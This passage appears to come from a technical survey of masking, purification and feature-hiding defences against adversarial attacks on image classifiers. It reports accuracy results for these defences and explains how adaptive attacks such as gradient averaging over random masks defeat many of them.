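Xu and colleagues measured how much clean accuracy voting regains, again using VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with a masking rate of 3/4. The retrained network's accuracy was 75.89% with one mask per image, 81.78% with three, 82.65% with five and 82.97% with seven. The ordinary network scored 84.18% without masks.

Voting works because different masks hide different squares. Each mask hides a given square 75% of the time, so the chance that seven masks all hide it is 0.75⁷, or about 13%. Together, the seven copies therefore show about 87% of the image, and 20 copies would show about 99.7%. The defence as a whole hides very little of the image, even though each copy is 75% masked.

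Voting can only correct errors that come from an unlucky mask. If each of the seven copies had an independent 75.89% chance of being right, a majority would be right about 94% of the time. The measured accuracy of 82.97% is far lower because the copies tend to fail on the same images, many of which the ordinary network presumably also gets wrong. That explains why the gains level off after about five masks.

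The copies also bring back the attacked pixels, so voting improves robust accuracy less than clean accuracy. Guo and colleagues averaged the predictions from quilted images with those from ten total-variation reconstructions. This raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 70.1% to 72.4%, but accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack stayed at about 64%. Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern on MNIST digits in *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, where taking more transformed copies raised clean accuracy but left accuracy on attacked images roughly unchanged.

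### Reading all the outputs instead of counting votes

For each copy of a CIFAR-10 image, the network outputs ten class probabilities, but a vote counts only the most probable class. Kou and colleagues replaced the vote with a small second classifier that uses all the probabilities.

Suppose the defence makes 50 random copies of a handwritten 6. The network calls 28 of them a 5, with probabilities of around 0.55, and the other 22 a 6, with probabilities of around 0.9. A vote returns 5. But if transformed 5s nearly always produce 50 confident answers of "5", while transformed 6s often produce this kind of split, then 6 is the better answer. (The numbers are invented, but Kou and colleagues show 6s that drift towards 5 in this way.)

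The method collects the probabilities from 50 or 100 random copies, builds a smoothed histogram for each class and passes the histograms to the second classifier. The original network does not change. The second classifier learns only from clean images, 1,000 for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

A classifier that learns to recognise damaged clean images can also recognise some attacked ones, because strong transformations make the two behave alike. Pixel deflection, for example, replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones. After deflection, a vote correctly classified 78% of clean 8s and 24% of attacked 8s. It put the clean 8s it got wrong in the same classes as the attacked 8s, such as 2 and 3. With 800 deflections in an image of 784 pixels, the differences between the digits also disappeared, so the classifier could not learn to tell them apart.

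Their simplest transformation adds random noise to every pixel, and the size of the noise sets its strength. Kou and colleagues chose the size that recovered the most images from each attack, whatever it did to clean accuracy. The results on CIFAR-10 below use a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, as the second classifier:

| Largest noise per pixel, out of 255 | Attack | Clean, by vote | Clean, by second classifier | Attacked, by vote | Attacked, by second classifier |
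|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | DeepFool | 97.8% | 98.6% | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| 10 | Carlini–Wagner | 95.8% | 97.7% | 85.5% | 87.6% |
| 40 | I-FGSM | 47.3% | 73.8% | 26.5% | 40.7% |

The clean figures cover only images that the network classified correctly without the defence, and the attacked figures only images on which the attack had succeeded, so accuracy without the defence is 100% and 0% respectively. DeepFool stops soon after it crosses a class boundary, so a little noise is often enough to push the image back. I-FGSM goes well past the boundary, and reversing it takes far more noise, which also causes the network to misclassify many clean images.

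The second classifier helps most when the noise does the most damage. With noise of up to 40, it recovers about half of the clean accuracy that voting loses. Across all the attacks and transformations on CIFAR-10, it beat voting by an average of 6.4 points on clean images and 3.6 points on attacked ones. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one type of second classifier lowered accuracy on DeepFool images from 92.4% to 55.6%.

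Kou and colleagues tested the complete defence only against an attack that relies on its final answers. The attack had to change images more to fool the second classifier than to fool a vote. They left attacks with full knowledge of the defence to future work, noting that 50 to 100 copies per image would make such attacks slow.

### Training on masked images

A classifier can get a masked image wrong because too little evidence remains, or because it has never seen an image full of black squares. The journal version of *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* provides results that can separate these two causes. An ordinary VGG16 scores 84.18% on complete CIFAR-10 images and 49.39% on masked ones. After training with masks, the network scores 82.65% on masked images, recovering about 33 of the 35 points lost to masking.

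Most of the original loss therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with masked images rather than from missing information. This applies to the full defence, whose 20 masks together show almost the entire image. With a single mask, which hides three quarters of the image, the retrained network scored 75.89%, a larger loss than with all 20.

A defender can't always retrain the network, which may belong to someone else or be too expensive to train again. The alternative is to fill in the hidden part so that the image looks ordinary again.

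### Rebuilding the hidden part

ME-Net, a defence by Yang and colleagues, randomly masks an image and then reconstructs it. It treats the image as a matrix and uses the regularity of the rows and columns to fill the gaps. Suppose the two rows of a tiny image are (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.2, ?). If one row is a multiple of the other, the missing value must be 0.3. A matrix with this property has rank 1. Photographs are less regular, but the sum of a few rank-1 matrices is often a close approximation. Yang and colleagues found that most MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN images need fewer than five of these matrices to capture 90% of their energy, which is the sum of their squared values.

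ME-Net searches for the matrix M̂ with the smallest nuclear norm that still roughly agrees with the visible pixels. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when a few patterns are enough to describe the matrix. An attack can survive this step. If the attacker raises the 0.6 in the example to 0.66, the missing value becomes 0.33, so the reconstruction spreads the change to a pixel that the mask had hidden. The method relies on the attack being less regular than the image, so that a few patterns cannot reproduce the attack.

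Yang and colleagues trained networks on reconstructed CIFAR-10 images at several masking rates and attacked them with a budget of 8/255. One attacker designed the changes on a separately trained copy of the network. Another knew the whole defence. Because the reconstruction has no usable gradient, this attacker calculated the changes as though it left the image unchanged.

| Average share hidden | Clean accuracy | Attack made on a separate network | Attack with full knowledge |
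|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 91.3% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 92.1% | 81.8% | 35.1% |
| 50% | 89.2% | 70.9% | 41.6% |

Hiding more of the image makes the defence weaker against the uninformed attacker and stronger against the informed one. The uninformed attacker makes the attack on a separate network, and hiding and rebuilding 10% of the image already disrupts most of the change. Hiding more removes evidence and perhaps leaves the network less certain, so the rest of the attack causes more misclassifications. The informed attacker gets past a light mask easily, but a heavier mask makes the attack harder to calculate. A defender who tuned the masking rate against one attacker would therefore choose the worst of the three settings against the other.

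With 10% of the input hidden, clean accuracy is slightly higher than without the defence. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training on ten differently masked versions of each image, which works like extra training data.

How much clean accuracy a defence loses for a given gain in robust accuracy depends heavily on the images. Yang and colleagues raised the average share of pixels hidden from 10% to 70% and tested against a 1,000-step attack with full knowledge of the defence. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, clean accuracy fell from 99.2% to 96.8% and robust accuracy rose from 18.9% to 82.6%. On SVHN, with a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 96.0% to 88.3% and robust accuracy rose from 7.2% to 43.4%. The handwritten digits in MNIST contain few patterns, so the 30% of pixels left visible determine most of the hidden ones.

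Heavy masking lowered clean accuracy less when combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, hiding 50% of the input instead of 10% lowered clean accuracy only from 85.5% to 84.0% and raised robust accuracy from 47.4% to 52.8%. Adversarial training without masks gave 79.4% clean accuracy and 45.0% robust accuracy.

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, use a trained network to fill in the hidden parts of an image. Their defence, IMPure, cuts an ImageNet picture into 16-by-16-pixel squares and randomly divides them into groups. It hides each group in turn and predicts it from the others. The finished picture contains no original pixels, and IMPure never uses the attacked version of a square to predict that square.

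The attack can still get through via similar squares elsewhere in the image. Across a large area of grass, for example, the attack may look much the same, and the network may copy it from one part to another. To counter this, Liu and colleagues mix parts of the attacked image back into the rebuilt one during training, and penalise the network when the mixture produces internal features that differ from those of the clean image.

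The argument for removing the attack completely uses a linear model like that of Goodfellow and colleagues. In this model, the attack shifts the output by ε·a·n, where ε is the change at each pixel, a is the average size of the weights, and n is the number of pixels. Halving the change at every pixel leaves half of the shift, and so does removing the change from half of the pixels. An attack reduced from 16 brightness levels to 1 keeps a sixteenth of its effect. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that a defence must remove everything, because a sixteenth of the shift changes the label only if the clean image was already close to a class boundary.

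Liu and colleagues tested IMPure with a large budget of 16/255 and an attacker who did not know about it. On Inception V3, another standard network, they compared it with earlier defences, using only images that the network had classified correctly:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.04% |
| Random resizing and padding | 95.6% | 3.7% |
| ComDefend, a learned compression method | 89.4% | 38.8% |
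| An earlier reconstruction network | 94.0% | 60.8% |
| IMPure | 87.3% | 75.0% |

IMPure's accuracy ranged from 58.5% to 84.3% across nine attacks. Its training images, unlike those of Kou and colleagues' second classifier, included examples of all nine, so the results do not show how well IMPure copes with an unfamiliar attack.

### What rebuilding can and cannot restore

Rebuilding a masked image makes it resemble the images the classifier was trained on. Rebuilding relies on a prior, which is general knowledge of what images look like. ME-Net assumes that a few patterns describe the image, while IMPure uses what its network learned from training photographs as its prior. If the classifier has never seen masks, rebuilding can recover much of the accuracy lost to the black squares.

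Reconstruction cannot recover evidence about the label that the mask has deleted. Suppose a mask hides the left side of a digit and the visible part fits a 3 and an 8 equally well. If both digits are equally common, a reconstruction that draws in the missing strokes will be wrong half of the time, even if every picture it produces looks like a perfect digit. If 90% of such digits are 3s, a reconstruction that always draws a 3 will be right 90% of the time, but so will a classifier that always labels these masked digits as 3s. By the data-processing inequality, the rebuilt image contains no more information about the digit's label than the visible pixels and the prior supplied.

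Reconstructing a masked image may even hide the loss of information. A classifier can respond to a half-covered digit with low confidence because part of the digit is visibly missing, but a sharp, incorrect reconstruction contains no sign that anything was lost.

Diffusion purification, a more recent kind of reconstruction, has the same limit. It adds enough random noise to the whole image to obscure the attack, then removes the noise with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. The amount of noise corresponds to the masking rate. *NADD* (2026) cites a theorem that attacked and clean images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. But the noise also obscures the object, and the model may produce a convincing picture of something else. *NADD* calls this purification error and proposes a method to improve the trade-off between adding more noise and reconstructing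 the image faithfully.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purified images respond to small local changes. Few regions respond as the original clean image does. In many others, the purifier suppresses the change or redirects it into a smooth, consistent pattern. Diffusion purifiers also alter clean images more than simple filters such as blurring and JPEG compression, which largely preserve the input's structure.

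## What remains when the attacker knows the defence

Most attacks follow the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss at each pixel. Guo and colleagues thought a strong transformation should be random and have no usable gradient. Their two preferred defences, total-variation minimisation and quilting, have both properties. These properties make a harmful change harder to calculate, but one may still exist.

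An attacker who knows the defence has the network's weights, the code of the transformation and the probability of each mask. The attacker still doesn't know which mask the defence will draw for a particular image.

### Two tools for attacking a transformation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use one tool for randomness and another for missing gradients.

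For randomness, the attacker averages. Suppose a defence hides 75% of the pixels at random. The gradient for a single mask is zero at every hidden pixel, and a change that suits this mask may fail on the next one. The attacker therefore draws k masks, calculates a gradient for each and moves the image in the direction of the average:

(1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(h(gᵢ(x)), y)

Here gᵢ is the transformation with the i-th mask, h is the classifier and J is the loss. With 40 masks, the chance that all of them hide a given pixel is 0.75⁴⁰, about 1 in 100,000. The attacker draws new masks at every step, so the finished change tends to work on masks the attacker never tried. This method is called expectation over transformation.

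For missing gradients, the attacker substitutes a smooth function. With 8 brightness levels, a pixel at 0.450 rounds to 0.429 and so does a pixel at 0.451, so the true gradient is zero and an attack that follows it goes nowhere. Instead, the attacker runs the real transformation to get z = g(x), calculates the gradient at z, and applies it to x as though g had returned its input unchanged:

∇ₓ J(h(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z J(h(z), y), at z = g(x)

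This works when g(x) resembles x, which a defence usually needs to keep its clean accuracy. A transformation that preserves the image well is therefore also easy to approximate. If g changes the image a lot, the attacker can train a small network to imitate it and use that network's gradient.

Athalye and colleagues used averaging against cropping, substitution against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both against total-variation minimisation and quilting. The strongest of these defences had kept over 60% accuracy in Guo and colleagues' tests. Under the new attack its accuracy was 0%, and the network gave every image the wrong label that the attacker had picked in advance. The change had a Euclidean length of 1% of the image's length, the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues considered and a sixth of the one they used against their retrained networks. Those networks had given up 6 to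 11 points of clean accuracy. (Athalye and colleagues attacked a different network, Inception V3, after reproducing the original results on it.)

Averaging gradients also defeated random masks on internal features. Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen values in each layer of a network, and its designers had tested it only with a one-step attack. Averaging ten gradients per step lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at the usual limit of 0.031 (8/255).

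*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for software agents that read web-shop pages, and its results follow the same pattern. JPEG compression lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points. Accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression, but only 8.3% when the attacker did. Random noise lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points, and accuracy under attack fell from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attacker knew about the noise. The test used only 60 pages, so the figures are rough, but the drops are large.

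### When the designers have already tried an adaptive attack

By 2020, most designers of defences tested them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had passed such a test.

ME-Net, the defence that masks an image and rebuilds it from a few patterns, was among them. Yang and colleagues had already attacked it with the substitution trick, but they took the gradient at each step from a single random mask. Tramèr and colleagues repeated that attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and measured 35% accuracy, in line with the original results. When they averaged the gradient over 40 masks, accuracy fell to 15%. For a version of ME-Net that rebuilds the image with the nuclear norm, it fell to 13%.

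When the defence was combined with adversarial training, its accuracy under attack still fell from 50% to 32%. The same type of network exceeds 40% with adversarial training alone, so the combination loses the advantage it had in the original tests. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to produce useful examples.

The remaining 15% may have little to do with the masks the defence applies at test time. Tramèr and colleagues switched off the masking and attacked the trained network directly, but could not push its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked and rebuilt images seems to have made the network itself slightly robust, though the researchers leave open whether a better attack would break it.

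Another of the thirteen, Mixup Inference, works like a soft mask. It multiplies the whole image by 0.6 and adds 0.4 times another image chosen at random, then averages the network's outputs over 15 such mixtures. Its designers attacked several mixtures separately and averaged the resulting perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. This attack was weak because averaging perturbations that fail individually rarely produces one that succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues instead calculated each step's gradient through all the mixtures, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The underlying network, which had adversarial training, scores 42.5% without mixing.

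### Why training for the mask undoes its protection

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, ask whether more randomness would help. Most of the earlier defences used so little randomness that attackers didn't need to average gradients over several random draws at each step. Against Guo and colleagues' defence, the attack with averaging used 30,000 gradient calculations per image and succeeded every time. An ordinary attack with smaller steps used 1,000 and succeeded 99.0% of the time. Each step uses a new random draw, so taking many small steps also averages over the draws.

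A more random defence does make the attack harder, but it also makes the classifier worse on clean images. The defender then retrains the classifier on transformed images to recover the lost accuracy. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining removes the protection. In the extreme case, the classifier F becomes invariant to the transformation t, which means that

F(t(x)) = F(x)

for every input x and every random draw. The defence then never changes an answer, whether or not someone has attacked the image, so any change that fools the bare classifier also fools the defended one.

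They prove a version of this for a task with a single feature x. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x is normally distributed with mean y and variance 1. The attacker can move x by up to ε. The argument goes through four stages:

1. Without a defence, the best classifier predicts the sign of x.
2. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance σ². Both classes move up by 1 on average, so the −1 class is now centred on the decision boundary and the classifier gets half of it wrong.
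3. The defender retrains the classifier, which moves the boundary up by 1. The classifier now predicts the sign of x + θ − 1.
4. The defender takes a majority vote over many draws of θ. The noise cancels out, and the vote returns the sign of x, exactly as in the first stage.

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.5 (values chosen for illustration), their formulas give:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, all inputs | Correct answers that survive the attack |
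|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues use the last column as their measure of robustness. It rises when the defence adds noise and falls back as the classifier recovers its clean accuracy. They prove that, in this setting, more invariance always means less protection. The middle column, which shows robust accuracy over all inputs, is less favourable to the defence. With these values, the noise never raises it, because the classifier gives fewer correct answers, even though those that remain are a little harder to overturn.

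Their main experiment uses BaRT, a defence that applies several randomly chosen image transformations in random order. It took three years for anyone to break the full version, which draws on 25 transformations. BaRT's designers had tested it with approximate gradients, which *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) warns can make an attack weak and its results misleading.

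Gao and colleagues applied up to six of the transformations to a ten-class subset of ImageNet, on which the undefended network is 96.9% accurate. The attacker had a budget of 8/255, and each prediction was a majority vote over 500 random draws. Retraining the network on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. They found the same trade-off with random noise. Before retraining, strong noise almost always stopped attacks aimed at a particular wrong label, but these attacks succeeded far more often after retraining.

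Random masks fit this account well when the attack is dense. In Xu and colleagues' defence, retraining and voting together recovered nearly all the clean accuracy lost to masking. That is close to the fourth stage, so an attack averaged over masks should remove much of the protection. Their published test doesn't show whether it would, because the attacker ignored the masks.

### Where the argument stops

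The proof covers one feature with normally distributed noise, and the experiments cover only dense attacks. Patches are different because one mask can hide the entire attack, and a classifier that copes well with masks will then label the image correctly. In this case, training for the mask is what makes the defence work. (A classifier that was invariant even on patched images would not need the mask, but ordinary training on masked images does not achieve that.)

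Randomness also helps against an attacker who can only send images to the classifier and read its answers. The answers vary between queries, which makes it hard to tell whether a small change to an image has helped. Gao and colleagues accept that this slows down an attacker with few queries. With more queries, the attacker may work out the transformation and do the averaging on a private copy, unless the defender keeps changing the set of transformations. Their shorter account, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, reports no evidence that such defences work against an attacker with full knowledge, with the exception of randomised smoothing, which adds noise to prove a guarantee.

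They also suggest that randomness works better when the task is divided into independent parts, each sufficient for a correct answer. For example, some spoken keywords are recognisable from any one of several frequency bands. If the defence picks a band at random, the attacker has to fool the classifier on all of them. A mask could work the same way if several parts of an image each identified the object and one attack could not easily fool the classifier on all of them.

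### Telling real robustness from hidden gradients

If an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attacker's gradients may be useless. Raising the perturbation budget helps to tell the two apart. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one attack on a network for reading ballots left 16% accuracy even though it could set every pixel to any value, so the attack was not working properly.

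Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, applied this test to defences that compress an ImageNet photograph and decompress it before classification. Some compression networks replace the lost detail with plausible new texture, such as leaves on a tree, so that the result looks like a natural photograph. Räber and colleagues call this realism. One network, CRDR, lets the user set the amount of realism. The attack below takes 400 steps and uses the gradient of the whole defence, and the test covers 5,000 images:

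| Defence | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, a learned compressor | 79.20% | 79.06% | 78.92% | 79.18% | 77.84% |
| JPEG | 71.02% | 1.44% | 0.26% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.14% | 19.60% | 7.68% | 1.52% | 0.26% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.02% | 36.92% | 19.22% | 6.46% | 1.30% |

Hyperprior looks by far the best, but its accuracy barely changes when the attack budget grows eightfold. Räber and colleagues replaced its gradients with random numbers and got almost the same results, so the real gradients had not helped the attacker. They then trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and attacked using that network's gradients, which reduced accuracy at 4/255 to 0.98%.

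CRDR's accuracy falls steadily towards zero as the attack budget grows, which suggests that the attack is working and that some of the robustness at small budgets is real. At 4/255, more realism raises robust accuracy from 7.68% to 19.22%. Part of that gain comes from better clean accuracy, but the share of correct answers that survive the attack also rises, from 17% to 31%. Even so, the loss of clean accuracy is large. The same paper reports about 81% clean accuracy for a classifier without compression, some 19 points more than the more realistic version achieves.

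An attack can pass the budget test without being the strongest possible. With ten steps instead of 400, the high-realism version appears to have 36.10% robust accuracy at 4/255. This falls to 20.84% at 100 steps and 19.94% at 200, and has nearly levelled off by 400. But an attack with many steps can still use poor gradients. When the defence compresses an image with JPEG 50 times in a row, accuracy at 8/255 is 67.92% under an attack that calculates its gradient through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% under one that calculates it through a single round. Räber and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in CRDR, so 19.22% is best read as an upper limit.

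Compression also did not help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues added CRDR to eleven leading models from RobustBench. All eleven lost 1.4 to 2.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.9 to 6.0 points of robust accuracy at 4/255. They suggest that compression may remove the features these models learned to rely on.

Diffusion purifiers are harder to test because they are random and each gradient takes a long time to calculate. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack made these defences look more robust than they are, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes them as particularly vulnerable once the attacker has accurate gradients. Räber and colleagues needed two high-end processors for two days to attack 64 images. Allowing for errors on clean images, they estimate about 20% accuracy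 at 8/255. Athalye and colleagues consider two defences equally robust if they fail equally often, even if one takes ten times as long to attack.

### What a fair report contains

Results at a single masking rate can't show whether a defence hides too much or too little, so a fair report gives accuracy at several rates. *Concept-Based Masking* does this for a few. When its masking rate rises from 6% to 7%, clean accuracy falls from 97.9% to 96.8%, and accuracy with the smallest patch rises from 94.4% to 95.4%. Raising the rate to 10% lowers clean accuracy by another 1.2 points and adds only 0.2 points against that patch. A reader who saw only the 10% result would not know that 7% was nearly as robust and more accurate on clean images.

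Each masking rate tested needs its own adaptive attack, because the best rate can depend on what the attacker knows, as it did for ME-Net. The attacker should average over masks drawn at that rate, find a usable substitute for any part of the defence without gradients, and continue until more iterations make no difference. Raising the perturbation budget then helps to catch a broken attack, since accuracy should approach zero when the budget is large enough.

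Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and keeping the most successful one for each image. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them for each image.

The report should give clean accuracy with the defence on, at the same masking rate and number of votes as under attack. Otherwise, the results could combine the high clean accuracy of 20 votes with the apparent robustness of one unpredictable mask. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack should both cover all the test images, including those the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The curve should start at a masking rate of zero, for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, so that readers can see what the mask adds to each.

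## Choosing which features to hide

A defence can rank the features and hide the ones that help the attacker more than the classifier, instead of choosing them at random. The ranking was given in the linear example, but a real defence has to estimate it, using either a score or a rule about where the useful evidence usually is.

### Scoring features by how far an attack moves them

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCloak*, mask the features that an image network calculates just before its final layer turns them into class scores. Their algorithm has four steps:

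1. Take a training image and make an attacked copy with FGSM, the one-step attack from the panda example.
2. Run both images through the network and record their features.
3. For each feature, add the absolute difference between the two values to a running total.
4. After the last image, set the mask to 0 for the features with the largest totals and to 1 for the rest.

If an image has features (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and its attacked copy has (2.1, 1.7, 0.8), the absolute differences of 0.1, 1.2 and 0.2 are added to each feature's total, so the second feature is the strongest candidate for hiding. The finished mask is the same for every image, and the network does not have to be retrained.

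The main test used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet with 164 layers and 256 features:

| Features hidden | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.3% | 29.6% |
| 1% | 93.7% | 39.2% |
| 2% | 91.3% | 42.3% |
| 6% | 90.2% | 41.7% |

Hiding the first 1% of features (two or three) raises attacked accuracy by almost ten points and lowers clean accuracy by about half a point. Hiding the next 1% raises attacked accuracy by three more points but lowers clean accuracy by more than two. After that, attacked accuracy stops rising, while clean accuracy gradually falls by another point.

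The large early gain seems to be specific to this ResNet. In a wide residual network, hiding 9% of the features raised accuracy under attack from 25.5% to 29.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. In a VGG network, hiding 10% raised accuracy under attack from 23.6% to 26.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points.

These gains may not hold against a better attack. Gao, Wang and colleagues made one set of attacked images and tested it on every version of the network, so the attack never adapted to the mask. The attack was weak, since it left the undefended ResNet with 29.6% accuracy, while step-by-step attacks usually reduce ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to about 0%. A fixed mask only multiplies each feature by 0 or 1, so an informed attacker can follow the gradient through the 99% of features that remain, without the tools that Athalye and colleagues used against random transformations.

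DeepCloak's score also ignores how useful a feature is. In the linear example, the attack moves every feature by 0.4, so the strong feature would get the same score as the weak ones. Dividing each change by the distance between that feature's two class averages would separate them, giving 0.13 for the strong feature and 0.67 for each weak one. The score depends on a feature's scale too. Doubling one feature and halving its weight in the final layer would leave every prediction unchanged but double that feature's score.

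Later methods consider how useful each feature is. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes one that adds features one at a time, choosing each to preserve the balance between accuracy and robustness. It trains a pool of classifiers, the first on the best feature, the next on the best two, and so on, then combines them at random when it labels an input.

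Training on attacked inputs can also select features without an explicit score. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tests this with a small artificial model and data whose non-robust features (useful on clean inputs but easy for an attacker to manipulate) were known to the researchers. In two of the settings, ordinary training kept every feature, while adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust ones. Real images have no such list of non-robust features to check against. Some attacks may not use non-robust features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, and a score that detects only non-robust features could miss them.

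### When hiding costs no clean accuracy

Marzi and colleagues use a sparsifying front end that keeps only an image's largest wavelet coefficients, so it computes a new mask for each image. In a test on the digits 3 and 7, they retrained the linear classifier on the sparsified images. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 98.20% to 98.59%, and accuracy under an informed attack rose from 0% to 94.62%.

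Four pixels are enough to show why clean accuracy need not fall. Take the image (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and describe it as a sum of four patterns:

| Pattern | Coefficient in the image |
|---|---|
| Overall brightness, (½, ½, ½, ½) | 1.0 |
| Left half against right half, (½, ½, −½, −½) | 0.6 |
| First pixel against second, (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third pixel against fourth, (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) | 0 |

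Keeping the two largest coefficients hides half of the description but reproduces the image exactly, because the other two are zero. An attacker who ignores the front end might change the pixels by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). This change consists entirely of the last two patterns, so the front end removes all of it. An informed attacker would instead use (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which lowers the second coefficient from 0.6 to 0.4, and the front end would remove none of it. The defence still helps because it leaves the attacker fewer patterns to use.

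The attacker might also try to change which coefficients are largest. Marzi and colleagues prove that this is impossible if

λ / ε > 2M

where λ is the smallest coefficient that the front end keeps, ε is the largest change per pixel, and M is the largest sum of absolute values in any one pattern. In the example, λ is 0.6 and M is 2, so the selection is safe for any ε below 0.15. The condition favours patterns that cover only a few pixels, which is one reason for using wavelets.

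Real images are only approximately sparse, so the front end usually discards some evidence. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* reports that keeping 3.5% of the coefficients reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 99.31% to 98.97%, for a four-layer network that recognises all ten digits. At an attack budget of 0.2, the front end raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 5.12% to 61.04%. This attack repeatedly updated its estimate of which coefficients the front end would keep. A version that treated the front end as leaving the image unchanged was slightly weaker, reducing accuracy to 64.62%. These are good results against informed attackers, but handwritten digits have large uniform areas. Photographs contain more fine detail, so keeping so few coefficients would probably discard more evidence.

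### Hiding the background

A simple rule for photographs is to keep the object and hide everything else. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues tested this on two sets of images in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). One set contains ten kinds of everyday object cropped from MS-COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the mask hides about 44% of each crop. The other contains German road signs, and the mask hides about 75% of each image. They trained one network on whole images and another on foregrounds, then attacked each with ten steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

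| Images and training | Clean, whole image | Clean, foreground | PGD, whole image | PGD, foreground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, ordinary | 79.5% | 81.6% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Objects, adversarial | 61.5% | 72.9% | 30.8% | 53.6% |
| Road signs, ordinary | 98.0% | 98.0% | 18.7% | 38.4% |
| Road signs, adversarial | 89.5% | 91.2% | 55.3% | 64.6% |

Hiding the background never lowers clean accuracy here. With ordinary training, though, it barely helps against attacks on the images of everyday objects, because the attacker can still change the other 56% of the pixels. Combining the mask with adversarial training produces the large gains on these images.

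Part of that improvement may come from information that the mask adds. The defence takes the outlines of the everyday objects from the dataset's annotations instead of computing them from the pixels. The shape of an umbrella or a bottle is strong evidence of its class, and a black background makes the shape obvious. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply because it assumes that the defence has only the image to work with. The added information could help explain why clean accuracy rises by 11 points in the second row.

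The attacker in this test could change only foreground pixels, not the mask, so Vaishnavi and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what foreground masks can achieve. A working defence would need to find the object in an image that may have been attacked, and the network that finds it may also be vulnerable.

### Different masking rates for different features

A defence can also hide a larger share of the features it trusts less. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking*, insert a small network between the layers of an image classifier. It splits the features f into a discriminative part c₁, meant to carry the visible evidence about the class, and a remainder c₂ = f − c₁. Two random masks then hide different shares of each part before the defence adds them back together:

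f̂ = c₁ · M₁ + c₂ · M₂

No loss term specifies how the small network should make the split. If M₂ hides far more than M₁, evidence in c₂ often does not reach the classifier. Training for correct classification therefore tends to make the small network put the useful evidence in c₁.

Choosing which features to hide still involves a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, Liu, Chen and colleagues hid 1% of the discriminative part and raised the masking rate for the remainder from 0% to 90%. Clean accuracy fell throughout, while accuracy under most attacks rose at first and then fell.

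They also compared ways of choosing what to hide, masking the image itself and using adversarial training throughout. Without masks, accuracy was about 85% on clean images and 47.9% under PGD. Hiding 1% of the image at random lowered these figures to 77.8% and 45.5%. Selective hiding did better than random hiding on both measures. Using different masking rates for coarse and fine detail gave 82.3% and 50.1%, and the learned split gave 83.0% and 51.2%. The loss from random masking is surprisingly large. Xu and colleagues hid a third of each image without lowering clean accuracy, so the missing 1% probably doesn't explain all of it.

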